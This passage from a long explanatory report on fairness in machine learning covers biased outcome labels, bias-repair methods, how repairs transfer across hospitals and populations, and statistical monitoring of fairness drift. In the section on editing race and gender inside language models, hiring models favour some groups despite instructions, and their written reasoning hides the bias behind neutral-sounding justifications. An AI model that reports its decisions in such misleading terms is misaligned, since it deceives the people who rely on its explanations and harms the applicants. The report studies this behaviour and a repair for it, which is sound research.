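Roy and colleagues also examined three combinations of characteristics, which had the largest gaps of all, from an average of 58 points for insurance and disability to 70 points for race and insurance. But the smallest groups had only 30 to 45 patients, and the researchers had not planned to test these gaps for significance, so they do not present them as findings.

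### Biased outcome labels

Collecting more data reduces sampling error but does not fix errors in the recorded outcome. Toolkits compare predictions with the outcome column, which may record something other than what matters. The best-known example is a US healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra care. As Roy and colleagues explain, it used healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. Less money had been spent on black patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than white patients who were equally ill.

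A toolkit could miss this. Suppose, for example, that 80% of sick patients in group a have high costs, but only 50% in group b do, because sick patients in group b have less access to care. In both groups, a model flags 80% of high-cost patients and 10% of low-cost patients, regardless of their health.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, with high cost as the outcome | 80% | 80% |
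| False positive rate, with high cost as the outcome | 10% | 10% |
| Share of sick patients flagged | 66% | 45% |

If the auditor enters cost as the outcome, the toolkit reports perfect equalized odds, even though a sick patient in group b is 21 percentage points less likely to receive extra care. More data would narrow the interval around the toolkit's estimate without correcting the error. If access to care in group b then improved until 80% of its sick patients had high costs, the real gap would close, but the toolkit would report a gap of zero before and after the change.

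Hiring data have the same weakness, because they record past employers' choices. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that each group had the same base rate. The results appeared to reach parity on the usual measures. But a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which typically test employers with matched applications that differ only in the applicant's group.

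To detect biased labels, an auditor needs a second measure of the outcome, such as a medical examination of a random sample of patients. The sample must include enough sick patients from each group to keep sampling error small. Demographic parity avoids biased labels because it ignores outcomes, but it can't show whether the patients chosen were the ones who needed care.

### How practitioners use the tools

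Interview studies suggest that practitioners' main difficulties arise before and after the calculation. Lenders and Calders reviewed this research and found that auditors often don't know people's protected attributes, and that they wanted help separating random errors from systematic discrimination so that they wouldn't waste time on noise. In a summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that earlier research found a mismatch between how designers intended fairness tools to work and how people use them in organisations.

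Toolkit developers have put much of their effort into offering more options. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) notes that AI Fairness 360 often receives praise for its broad coverage. But adding another measure does not help a user who is unsure which existing one to choose.

Lenders and Calders also tested six graphical tools that require no programming. The tools were commonly weak at detecting complex bias, such as bias against intersecting groups, and at explaining its causes. FairVis, one of the better tools for intersecting groups, lets users hide any group below a chosen size. In Lenders and Calders' demonstration, it displayed the false negative rate for 1,555 black women, about 10% of whom had a high income. The rate was therefore based on only about 155 women, so if it were near 0.2, it would be uncertain by about ±6 percentage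 points, and comparing it with another group's rate would add more uncertainty.

### Failures the tools catch

Toolkits are good at finding large gaps between large groups when the recorded outcome is trustworthy. In the simulations by Roy and colleagues, the four characteristics with the biggest gaps were significant in all 16 tasks. With 500 positive cases in each of two groups, a 20-point gap in true positive rates is easy to detect, and the calculation takes very little computing once the data are in place.

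Bias-detection tools can also reveal that a model exaggerates a real difference between groups, which its overall accuracy would not show. Narla trained a model on a sample of 100,000 loans from Lending Club, a US lender. The lowest-income quarter of borrowers had defaulted 1.44 times as often as the highest-income quarter, but the model predicted default for them 2.78 times as often.

Another good use is to compare a new version of a model with the old one on the same people. Much of the sampling error then cancels out, because both versions are tested on the same mix of easy and difficult cases. Suppose the old version correctly identified 40 of the smaller group's 50 positive cases, and the new one misses eight of those 40 and identifies none of the other 10. If the versions were equally good, eight changes would all go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The developer can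 detect the deterioration with only 50 positive cases, before the new version affects anyone.

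## Removing bias from a model, and whether the repair holds on new data

Developers can try to close a fairness gap by changing the data before training, what the model learns during training, or how its scores become decisions afterwards. All three rely on measurements from an original dataset, so the repair can stop working if those measurements go out of date.

### Reweighting the training data

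Reweighting makes some training records count more than others, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the data the model learns from. Narla traces the method to work by Kamiran and Calders in 2012. A record from group g with outcome y gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of such records expected if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. The table shows the formula applied to the 2,000 loan applicants from the first section.

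| | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, would repay | 750 | 0.83 | 625 |
| Group a, would default | 250 | 1.50 | 375 |
| Group b, would repay | 500 | 1.25 | 625 |
| Group b, would default | 500 | 0.75 | 375 |

During training, the software multiplies the error on each record by its weight, so a mistake about a repayer in group b counts 1.5 times as much as the same mistake about a repayer in group a. Treating a proxy for group b as a sign of default also reduces the total error less than it would without the weights.

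Weighting the training data to balance two groups does not guarantee that a model will approve them at equal rates. A model that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters would approve 57.5% of each group in the weighted data. The weights don't apply to real applicants, so the same model would approve 65% of group a and 50% of group b.

The weights depend on each group's base rate. If repayment in group b falls to 25%, the correct weight for its repayers rises from 1.25 to 2. If a lender retrained on the new data with the old weights, the weighted data would show 62.5% of group a and 36% of group b repaying. A later section describes Amsterdam's use of reweighting on a welfare model.

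### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, to find out how much the main model reveals about group membership. The adversary tries to guess each person's group from the main model's output, or from its internal representation, which is the list of numbers a neural network computes from the inputs before making its prediction. Training repeats three steps:

1. The network converts each person's inputs into a representation and predicts the outcome from it.
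2. The adversary guesses the person's group from the representation, and training improves its guesses.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the outcome better and the adversary guesses worse.

The network therefore minimises

error in predicting the outcome − λ × adversary's error in predicting the group

where λ sets the importance of hiding the group. If λ is too high, the network discards useful information about the outcome as well.

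If no adversary could predict a person's group from the representation better than chance, the representation would have the same distribution in both groups, and any decision based on it would satisfy demographic parity. In practice, a developer knows only that one particular adversary failed. A variant of this method aims for equalized odds instead of demographic parity by comparing groups only among people with the same outcome.

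Suppose the network's representation simply sorts loan applicants into strong, middling and weak, as in the earlier advertising example. Both groups start with the same mix, so an adversary guessing an applicant's group is right half the time. After the campaign, half of group b is middling, compared with a fifth of group a. An adversary that guesses "group b" for middling applicants and "group a" for everyone else is now right 65% of the time. The 10-point gap in approvals opens without any change to the network.

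### Separate thresholds for each group

Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and sets a different cut-off for each group's scores. To select the same share s of every group, the developer chooses each threshold t so that

P(R ≥ t | G = g) = s

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive and false negative rates, so the developer has to look separately at the scores of people with positive and negative outcomes. Often no pair of fixed thresholds, one per group, meets this requirement, so the software randomly applies one of two thresholds to each person. Two identical applicants can then get different decisions. Narla had to fix the random seed for this step to get the same results from identical runs of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer.

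Suppose the lender wants to approve 65% of both groups. It lowers the threshold for group b until it approves 92% of the group's repayers and 38% of its defaulters. If a base-rate shift then cuts repayment in group b to 25%, the group's approval rate falls to 51.5%, leaving a gap of 13.5 points. The gap would have been 30 points without the repair, so the lowered threshold still reduces the disparity but no longer achieves parity.

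Separate thresholds also require the lender to know each applicant's group and use it in the decision. Giguere and colleagues note that some laws prohibit using race or sex in hiring decisions.

| Repair | What it takes from the original data |
|---|---|
| Reweighting | How common each outcome is in each group |
| Adversarial training for demographic parity | How the inputs are distributed in each group |
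| Thresholds for demographic parity | How the scores are distributed in each group |
| Thresholds for equalized odds | How the scores are distributed in each group among people with the same outcome |

A pure base-rate shift leaves thresholds for equalized odds valid but can undermine the other three repairs.

### Chest X-ray models at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether repairs made with one dataset hold on others. They trained 3,456 neural networks on a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. Each network had to detect either an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any abnormality. They trained one network for each combination of these four tasks with four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex together with race), six training methods, 12 settings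 per method and three random starts.

The methods were ordinary training, two that rebalance or reweight groups, two forms of adversarial training, and one that averages the network's parameters over the course of training. Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured gaps between groups in the errors most likely to delay treatment. These were the share of cases missed for the three diseases, and the share of ill patients classified as healthy for "no abnormality".

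On the Boston data, ordinary training produced error-rate gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was 20 points. Adversarial training and one of the reweighting methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But for "no abnormality", models with smaller error-rate gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps (a correlation of −0.85 for age), as the impossibility theorems predict.

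Models that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so elsewhere too, but their fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps on the other data. The highest correlation was 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age. Five of the 16 were negative, including −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, and three more were below 0.5.

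A negative correlation means that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, not that every repair did harm. In the other eight combinations the correlation was at least 0.5, so fairness in Boston was usually a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere. However, a hospital would not know in advance which case applied to it.

The change in a gap depends on how much the shift affects each group:

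new gap = old gap + change in one group's error rate − change in the other's

A model trained on the Californian data wrongly classified ill patients as healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. On the Boston data, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much demographic information each network retained. They froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict a patient's group from the network's representation. Networks that retained more of this information tended to have larger gaps in Boston, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the examples they report.

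The researchers also compared several ways of choosing a model to use elsewhere from those with adequate accuracy, across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model that retained the least demographic information led to smaller average gaps on new data than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, adversarial training produced the smallest average gap on new data.

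The direction of this result is plausible, but Yang and colleagues report an implausibly small P value, about 10⁻⁹³, for the comparison between the two ways of choosing a model. With 42 results on each side, the test they name cannot give a value below about 10⁻²⁴. They probably applied the test to their 1,000 random resamples of those results, which makes the evidence look far stronger than 42 settings can support.

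The researchers chose a new decision threshold for each dataset, so the study doesn't cover hospitals that install a finished model and keep its old threshold. Only the Boston and Californian datasets record race, so the results on race outside Boston depend on a single dataset. Yang and colleagues add that removing demographic information can be a mistake when it is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

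### Diagnosing why a repair fails

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) develops tests that identify which parts of the data differ between two places. The tests begin with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the paper's graph for skin disease, age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and all three affect the photograph.

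They then add the place where the data were collected as another possible cause. An arrow from place to condition would mean that patients of the same age and sex have different conditions in the two places. To test for an arrow, the researchers:

1. choose a variable and list its direct causes in the graph;
2. weight the records so that those causes are distributed equally in both places;
3. compare the weighted averages of the variable over many random resamples.

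A significant difference is evidence of an arrow, and the pattern of arrows shows which fairness measures should carry over. The demographic parity gap stays the same if P(X | G) is the same in both places, and the equalized odds gap does if P(X | Y, G) is the same. The earlier examples of concept shift and base-rate shift follow these rules.

Schrouff and colleagues first applied the tests to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 American cases and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1 percentage point to 13. The tests detected differences in patients' ages, in how common some conditions were among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images. For one condition in older women, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data. No single correction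 for base rates or age could address all these changes.

In Schrouff and colleagues' second example, a model used records from general intensive care units in Boston to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. Its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups. As a repair, they post-processed its predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age, then applied the model to specialised heart units in the same hospital.

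| | General units | Heart units |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap after repair | Almost 0 | 16 points |
| Accuracy gap after repair | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The repair worked almost perfectly in the general units but tripled the equalized odds gap in the heart units, where it had been only 5 points. One reason may be that the original model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the heart units. A correction that favours this group to fix the problem in the general units can overcompensate in the heart units.

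The tests found differences in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments. An obvious explanation is that patients enter a heart unit for different reasons, but the model's inputs did not include the reason for admission. One proposed remedy is to use only inputs whose relationships stay stable between places, but the graph left no such inputs in this case.

The diagnosis needs data from the new place, including outcomes, and a correctly drawn graph. A test can also miss a real difference if the sample is small. The diagnosis provides better evidence that a repair may fail than that it will hold.

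### Repairs for a changing mix of groups

Some methods are designed for a particular kind of shift, such as Giguere and colleagues' Shifty, which is designed for changes in the mix of subgroups. The user specifies a range of possible subgroup proportions, a fairness measure, a tolerance and a confidence level.

Shifty first uses part of the data to train a candidate model. It then tests the model on the rest, giving each record the weight

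share of its subgroup in the new population / share of its subgroup in the original data

where both shares count only the people the fairness measure covers. From the weighted records it calculates an upper confidence limit for the unfairness:

upper limit = weighted average + t × standard deviation / √n − tolerance

Here n is the number of relevant records and t comes from a standard statistical table. Shifty searches the user's range for the mix that gives the highest limit. If that limit is zero or less, Shifty returns the model. Otherwise, it reports "no solution found".

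The earlier lender's true positive rate for women fell 10 points below the rate for men when the share of younger women rose from one third to two thirds. If the user allows for that change, each younger woman's record gets a weight of 2 and each older woman's a weight of 0.5, and the gap in the weighted records is 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, Shifty would reject this model before the lender used it.

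Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records and on 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. They report that earlier methods sometimes broke their fairness guarantees when the population changed, while Shifty did not. With enough training data, it was as accurate as the alternatives and rarely failed to find a solution. But the researchers created the shifts by resampling, so the data within each subgroup stayed the same by design. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments on the same two datasets, which tests the original results but not whether real populations change in this way.

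*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* takes a different approach to the same kind of shift. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall selection rate can be anywhere between 40% and 80%, depending on the mix of the two groups. The overall rate stays constant as the mix changes only if the model selects both groups at the same rate. The method trains 30 simple models on differently weighted mixes and combines them to keep the overall rate near a chosen target as the mix changes.

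The researchers trained the new method on income data from California and tested it on 11 other states with different racial compositions. Its selection rate stayed closer to the target than that of every competing method in all 11. Two standard repairs, one applied during training and one afterwards, selected fewer people than intended in states with a larger share of White residents. This comparison favours the new method because the standard repairs are designed to equalize groups, not to hit an overall target. The new method's selection rate also varied somewhat between states, which differ in more than their racial mix. On the Adult census data, the new method lost more accuracy than its competitors when required to come close to demographic parity.

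### Synthetic training images

A model may perform badly for a group because it has seen few examples of that group. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) addressed this by adding synthetic images to the training data. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce medical images for a given diagnosis and, in some versions, a given sex or hospital. They then generated equal numbers of images for each sex or hospital, while keeping each disease as common as before, and trained a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images.

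For chest X-rays, the researchers trained on 201,055 images from California and tested on 17,723 from a different collection. Synthetic images raised the average AUC on the new data by 5.2% and reduced the AUC gap between the sexes by 44.6%. Both figures are relative to the baseline, and AUC does not measure errors at a fixed threshold. The second collection had no data on race, so the researchers could measure the racial gap only on the original data, where it narrowed by 31.7%.

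On microscope images of lymph nodes from a new hospital, the best version was 48.5% more accurate than a model trained on unaltered images, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real images with randomly varied colours. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and the simple colour changes dealt with most of that difference.

The largest improvements came in dermatology, when the training data included at most 100 images from patients of the less common sex. With synthetic images, the model detected 63.5% more of the high-risk conditions on new data. But the image generator had also learned from unlabelled images of the new populations. A hospital could do this before introducing a model only if it already had images of the relevant patients, taken with the relevant equipment.

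### Updating thresholds without outcomes

Asiaee and Aryan propose a repair for base-rate shift that uses inputs and group membership from the new population but no outcomes. It estimates each group's new base rate, corrects the predicted risks accordingly, and chooses new thresholds for demographic parity.

If the error rates have not changed, the selection rate reveals the base rate:

base rate = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

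For example, suppose a model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 selects 35% of a group. The group's base rate is then 0.15 / 0.6, or 25%. The method multiplies the odds at each predicted risk by

new odds of the outcome in the group / old odds of the outcome in the group

and sets the thresholds using the corrected risks.

Asiaee and Aryan tested this on the Adult census data, which they resampled to create base-rate shifts. The table shows the results with the original and updated thresholds.

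| Shift | Selection gap, original | Selection gap, updated | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups become more alike | 14.9 points | 0.4 points | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| Moderate shift | 18.9 points | 1.3 points | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| Groups move further apart | 21.6 points | 0.6 points | Not given | 80.6% |

Most of this benefit probably comes from choosing thresholds on recent data. In a separate simulation, the full method left a selection gap of 2.0 points, while new thresholds without the correction for base rates left 2.3. This makes sense because demographic parity depends only on how many people the model selects, which the lender can count.

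The estimated base rates matter more for predicting how many decisions will be wrong, and they can be badly wrong after a concept shift. In the earlier example, where people lost their jobs after applying, the lender still approved 50% of group b, so the formula would put the group's base rate at 50%, although only 25% repaid. The thresholds could still equalize approval rates, but the lender would greatly underestimate its losses and how many borrowers could not repay.

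### Thresholds in eight settings

A repair can fail on people who were not in the training data, even without a deliberate shift in the data. Narla applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, with 21 combinations of model and setting. The evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer and farm lending, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection, and two of them used the same law school data.

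| Selection gap before repair | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 5 and 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The best results were on the law school data, where one model's gap fell from 33 points to 1. Four of the five failures among models with large gaps depended on tiny groups. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, all four gaps narrowed.

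The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. Its gap grew from 24 points to 36. The software had chosen thresholds using the model's training records, which the random forest fitted perfectly, so its scores on them were unlike its scores for new students. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate records, the gap fell to less than 1 point. The same change reversed a failure in the healthcare data. For the other types of model, it made the repair somewhat less effective, perhaps because fewer records remained for training.

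Where the original gap was below 5 points, the three increases were small (0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points), and chance may explain some of them. Narla's advice to measure the gap before attempting a repair is still sensible, because if groups are already close, the thresholds may mostly fit noise.

A repair can also narrow the gap between groups while making the result worse for all of them. For the Lending Club model mentioned earlier, the repair cut the ratio of predicted default rates between the poorest and richest quarters of borrowers from 2.78 to 0.97. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, when only 20% actually defaulted. Part of this increase came about because the software chose thresholds that gave equal importance to accuracy on defaulters and repayers, which the original model had not done. After the repair, a lender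 that refused everyone predicted to default would have turned away many more poor borrowers than before.

### Editing race and gender inside language models

Another repair, suggested by interpretability research, is to find where a model represents a protected attribute and change that representation directly. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on language models that decide which job applicants to interview. They gave the models real résumés under names associated with different races and genders, so qualifications could not explain differences in the decisions.

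In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate had been enough to remove most bias. Karvonen and Marks made the tests more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by asking for only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the instructions, the models then consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias, because they justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms.

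The repair works on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. For each layer of the model, Karvonen and Marks:

1. collected activations from artificial texts about people of different races or genders, and averaged them for each group;
2. subtracted one average from the other, scaled the result and set its length to 1, which gives a direction u associated with the attribute;
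3. calculated the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along that direction;
4. moved every activation to the midpoint while the model processed a résumé.

For an activation v, the edit is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u is the activation's position along u. If the average positions are 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves to 2, as does one at 1.3. The rest of the activation stays the same.

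The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1 point. It changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings that had shown no bias. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, scores fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so a company that uses a commercial model through an online service normally cannot apply it.

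The repair held across more variation than most fairness experiments include. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using artificial texts and applied them to real résumés. They varied the company details, used four different anti-discrimination instructions, and asked for answers with and without written reasoning. They also removed names from the résumés and added membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The repair reduced the resulting bias, even though the texts used to find the directions were unrelated to these colleges.

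The setting was also narrow in that the résumés all came from information technology and the tests covered a handful of models. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks describe, removed only about half the racial bias in two smaller models and generalised poorly to differently worded prompts. The details of the method also matter, since setting the position along each direction to zero, instead of moving it to the midpoint, left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

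A model that treats matched résumés alike can still produce gaps between real groups of applicants. If the women in an applicant pool list less experience, a model that ignores gender may still interview fewer of them. An employer that wants equal selection rates or equal error rates would have to check those separately. It would also have to find the directions again in each new model, because the activations would have different meanings.

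### Removing features with sparse autoencoders

A single direction may be too crude if a model represents gender in several ways. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to concepts people can recognise. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and colleagues, uses such features in a repair method called SHIFT. Among the features that most affected a profession classifier, some responded to words about medicine or academia, while others detected the word "he" or female names.

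SHIFT starts with a classifier trained on misleading data. In one test, all the professors in the training biographies are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier can succeed by detecting gender. A person inspects the features that most affect its predictions and marks those irrelevant to the job. The method sets these features to zero and tests the classifier on balanced data, which include male nurses and female professors. Gender no longer predicts profession in these data, so the test checks whether the repair holds under a shift.

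*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) automated the choice of features and reports 88.5% accuracy at predicting profession on the balanced data. Accuracy at predicting gender was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A substantial gap remained after the repair, with accuracy at 76% for the worst-served combination of gender and profession.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into a benchmark with the score

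(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and balanced training would have given 90%, the score is 0.67. The benchmark uses product reviews as well as biographies. Calculating the score requires balanced data, and a company with enough of it could train on it from the start. The method is therefore most useful when a company can recognise an irrelevant feature but lacks the balanced data needed to train a model that ignores it.

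Removal can fail when several features represent the same thing. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined eight autoencoders in two ways and removed the 20 features most related to gender. When the researchers trained the autoencoders independently and pooled their features, the repair worked less well than the baselines. They suggest that the pool contained more than 20 similar gender features, so removing 20 left some in place. When they trained each autoencoder on what the previous ones had missed, the repair worked better than the baselines for all four pairs of professions tested.

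More recent work still uses the same biographies. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with a newer way of finding features in three language models. A person still has to identify which features are related to gender. These experiments vary the model and the way of choosing features more than the task. They also test what happens when a link the researchers already know about disappears. If a new proxy for gender appeared in later biographies, such as the name of a recently founded women's organisation, someone would have to notice the corresponding feature before SHIFT could remove it.

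## Monitoring fairness over time when outcomes are known

Monitoring is easiest when an organisation records each person's group and true outcome soon after every decision. Few organisations can do this, but the ideal case shows the best a monitor can achieve. With these records, a monitor can calculate any of the usual fairness gaps every month, but its designer still needs a rule for distinguishing drift from random variation.

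### Testing each time window

The simplest method is to divide time into windows and test each one separately. *Bias drift for models in production* explains how Amazon's SageMaker Clarify does this. The user picks a fairness measure, an allowed range (such as −10 to +10 percentage points) and a frequency (such as every two days). With that schedule, Clarify calculates the measure on the latest two days of data, puts a bootstrap confidence interval around it, and raises an alarm only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

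This prevents most alarms due to small samples, but it can be slow. If the interval is ±11 points, as in the earlier example with 50 positive cases in the smaller group, an alarm requires an observed gap of more than 21 points. If the true gap is 15 points, each window has about a 14% chance of an alarm, and the average wait is seven windows. Pooling the data from seven windows, instead of testing each window alone, would give an interval of about ±4 points, from 11 to 19, which is entirely outside the range.

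Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, although existing customers can still use it. It has also closed Model Monitor, the service that runs such checks on a schedule. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* suggests calculating each group's rates with open-source software and sending an alert when the gap between groups crosses a threshold. The suggested tools have default alert levels for accuracy and for changes in the inputs, but users must set their own fairness thresholds. They would also have to add confidence intervals themselves, because a plain threshold does not account for sampling error.

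### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one window to the next:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gapₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ reaches h

Here k is the gap the organisation tolerates and h is the total excess it allows to build up. The table shows five months with k = 0.05 and h = 0.10.

| Month | Gap | Gap − k | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 |
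| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 (alarm) |

A rule that alerts above 0.10 would never fire, because no month exceeds that level. The cumulative sum also gives a rough date for the change. It was last at zero in month one, so the excess probably began in month two.

A constant gap g triggers the alarm after about h / (g − k) months, or five months for a gap of 0.07 and one month for a gap of 0.15. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, years of good results do not delay the alarm once the gap starts to grow.

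The example treats each gap as exact, but in practice chance alone makes the gap positive if it is measured as the absolute difference between groups. With the earlier quarterly data, where the interval was ±22 points, a perfectly fair model would show an average gap of about 9 points. A monitor with the same k and h would probably raise a false alarm within a year. The designer must either set k above the gap that chance produces or track the signed difference.

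Narla tested a CUSUM monitor on the 21 combinations of model and setting described earlier, after their thresholds were adjusted for demographic parity. The monitor added up any amount by which a gap exceeded 11 points and raised an alarm when the total passed 10 points. Narla then simulated a drift in which each gap moved 60% of the way back to its size before the adjustment.

Nine models set off an alarm within two steps of deployment, because the repair had never brought their gaps below 10 points. One of them had improved from 29 points to 19, which might have counted as a success in a single audit. Five others set off alarms seven or eight steps into the drift, but all five used the same law school data. The remaining seven never set off an alarm. In six, the gap stayed below 10 points, while in the seventh it reached about 13 points just as the simulation ended. At that level the excess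 was 2 points per step, so an alarm would have followed within five more steps. Because Narla chose the size of each drift, these counts show how the monitor behaves but don't measure how often repairs fail in practice.

### False alarms and detection delay

A lower alarm level detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Roy and colleagues measured this trade-off in 48 runs, one for each of 16 simulated diseases in each of three simulated cohorts, with 40 windows of 1,200 patients per run. At window 20, they began lowering the model's scores for sick patients who had no insurance or were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. This widened the equalized-odds gap between them and commercially insured patients.

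The monitor used the first eight windows to estimate the normal gap and its standard deviation. It then added up any amount by which the observed gap exceeded the normal gap plus half a point. The table shows three alarm levels, as multiples of that standard deviation.

| | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes detected, out of 48 | 41 | 40 | 38 |
| Average delay when detected, in windows | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
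| False alarms before the change | 59 | 27 | 11 |
| Average windows between false alarms | 10 | 21 | 52 |

Doubling the alarm level cut false alarms by four fifths, but the monitor missed three more changes and the average detection delay grew from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. These averages understate the delay because they leave out the changes the monitor never detected.

The errors depended much more on the cohort than on the disease. At the middle level, one cohort produced all 27 false alarms and a second produced seven of the eight missed changes. The second cohort had the noisiest baseline, so the rule gave it the highest alarm level, which made real changes harder to detect. A level that works in one hospital may therefore fail in another, although three cohorts are too few to show how often this happens.

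The short baseline probably contributed to the false alarms. The standard deviation was about 5 points, so an average over eight windows has a standard error of about 1.8 points, more than three times the half-point allowance. If the baseline average is 1.8 points too low, the sum climbs by 1.3 points per window even when nothing has changed, and would reach the typical middle alarm level of 31 points in about 24 windows. We would lengthen the baseline before adjusting anything else.

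This kind of monitor also detects a gap only when it widens. The baseline gap in these simulations averaged about 20 points, and the monitor did not flag it. A hospital would need a separate limit on the size of the gap, as in Narla's version.

### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

Repeating a test every month raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many groups at once does. A lender that tests a fair model on new data at the 5% level every month for two years has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. If the lender instead tests all the accumulated data each month, the risk still increases with each test, but more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data.

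Clarify's rule makes false alarms less likely for a model well inside the allowed range. But a model whose true gap is exactly 10 points, the edge of the range, still has about a 2.5% chance of an alarm in each window, so checks every two days would almost certainly produce one within a year.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees for a monitor's intervals. A "pointwise sound" monitor has a small chance of error at each moment, but it will almost surely be wrong at some point in an endless run. A "uniformly sound" monitor has a small chance of ever being wrong, which is the guarantee an organisation needs if it checks its monitor every day and acts on the first bad result.

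In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) applied a permutation test after every new batch of data. The test compares the observed gap with the gaps that arise when group labels are shuffled. Without a correction for repeated testing, it sometimes detected unfairness sooner than the alternatives, but only in cases where it wrongly flagged fair models more than half the time. A simple correction, which halves the permitted error rate with each batch, limits false alarms but soon becomes very strict. Starting from 5%, a p-value below 0.00005 is required to flag unfairness at the tenth batch.

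### Methods that are valid at every moment

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with high probability, all contain the true value. Cano and colleagues give half-widths for a single rate that stays constant, such as one group's approval rate. After t decisions, with error probability δ, they are

ordinary interval: √( log(2/δ) / 2t )

confidence sequence: √( 1.1 × (2 log(π log(t) / √6) + log(2/δ)) / t )

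The table gives the results for δ = 5%.

| Decisions | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 points | ±28 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

A confidence sequence is roughly twice as wide as an ordinary interval because it has to remain valid whenever it is checked. It needs about 5,000 decisions to match the precision of an ordinary interval at 1,000. The uncertainty in a gap between two groups is larger still, because it combines the uncertainty of both.

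An average over the whole history is also slow to reflect recent changes. If a model has no gap for 10,000 decisions and then a 10-point gap for 1,000, with the same mix of groups throughout, the overall gap is only 0.9 points.

Chugg and colleagues take a different approach, in which an imaginary sceptic bets that the model is unfair. The sceptic starts with £1. For each pair of people, one from each group, the sceptic's wealth changes as follows:

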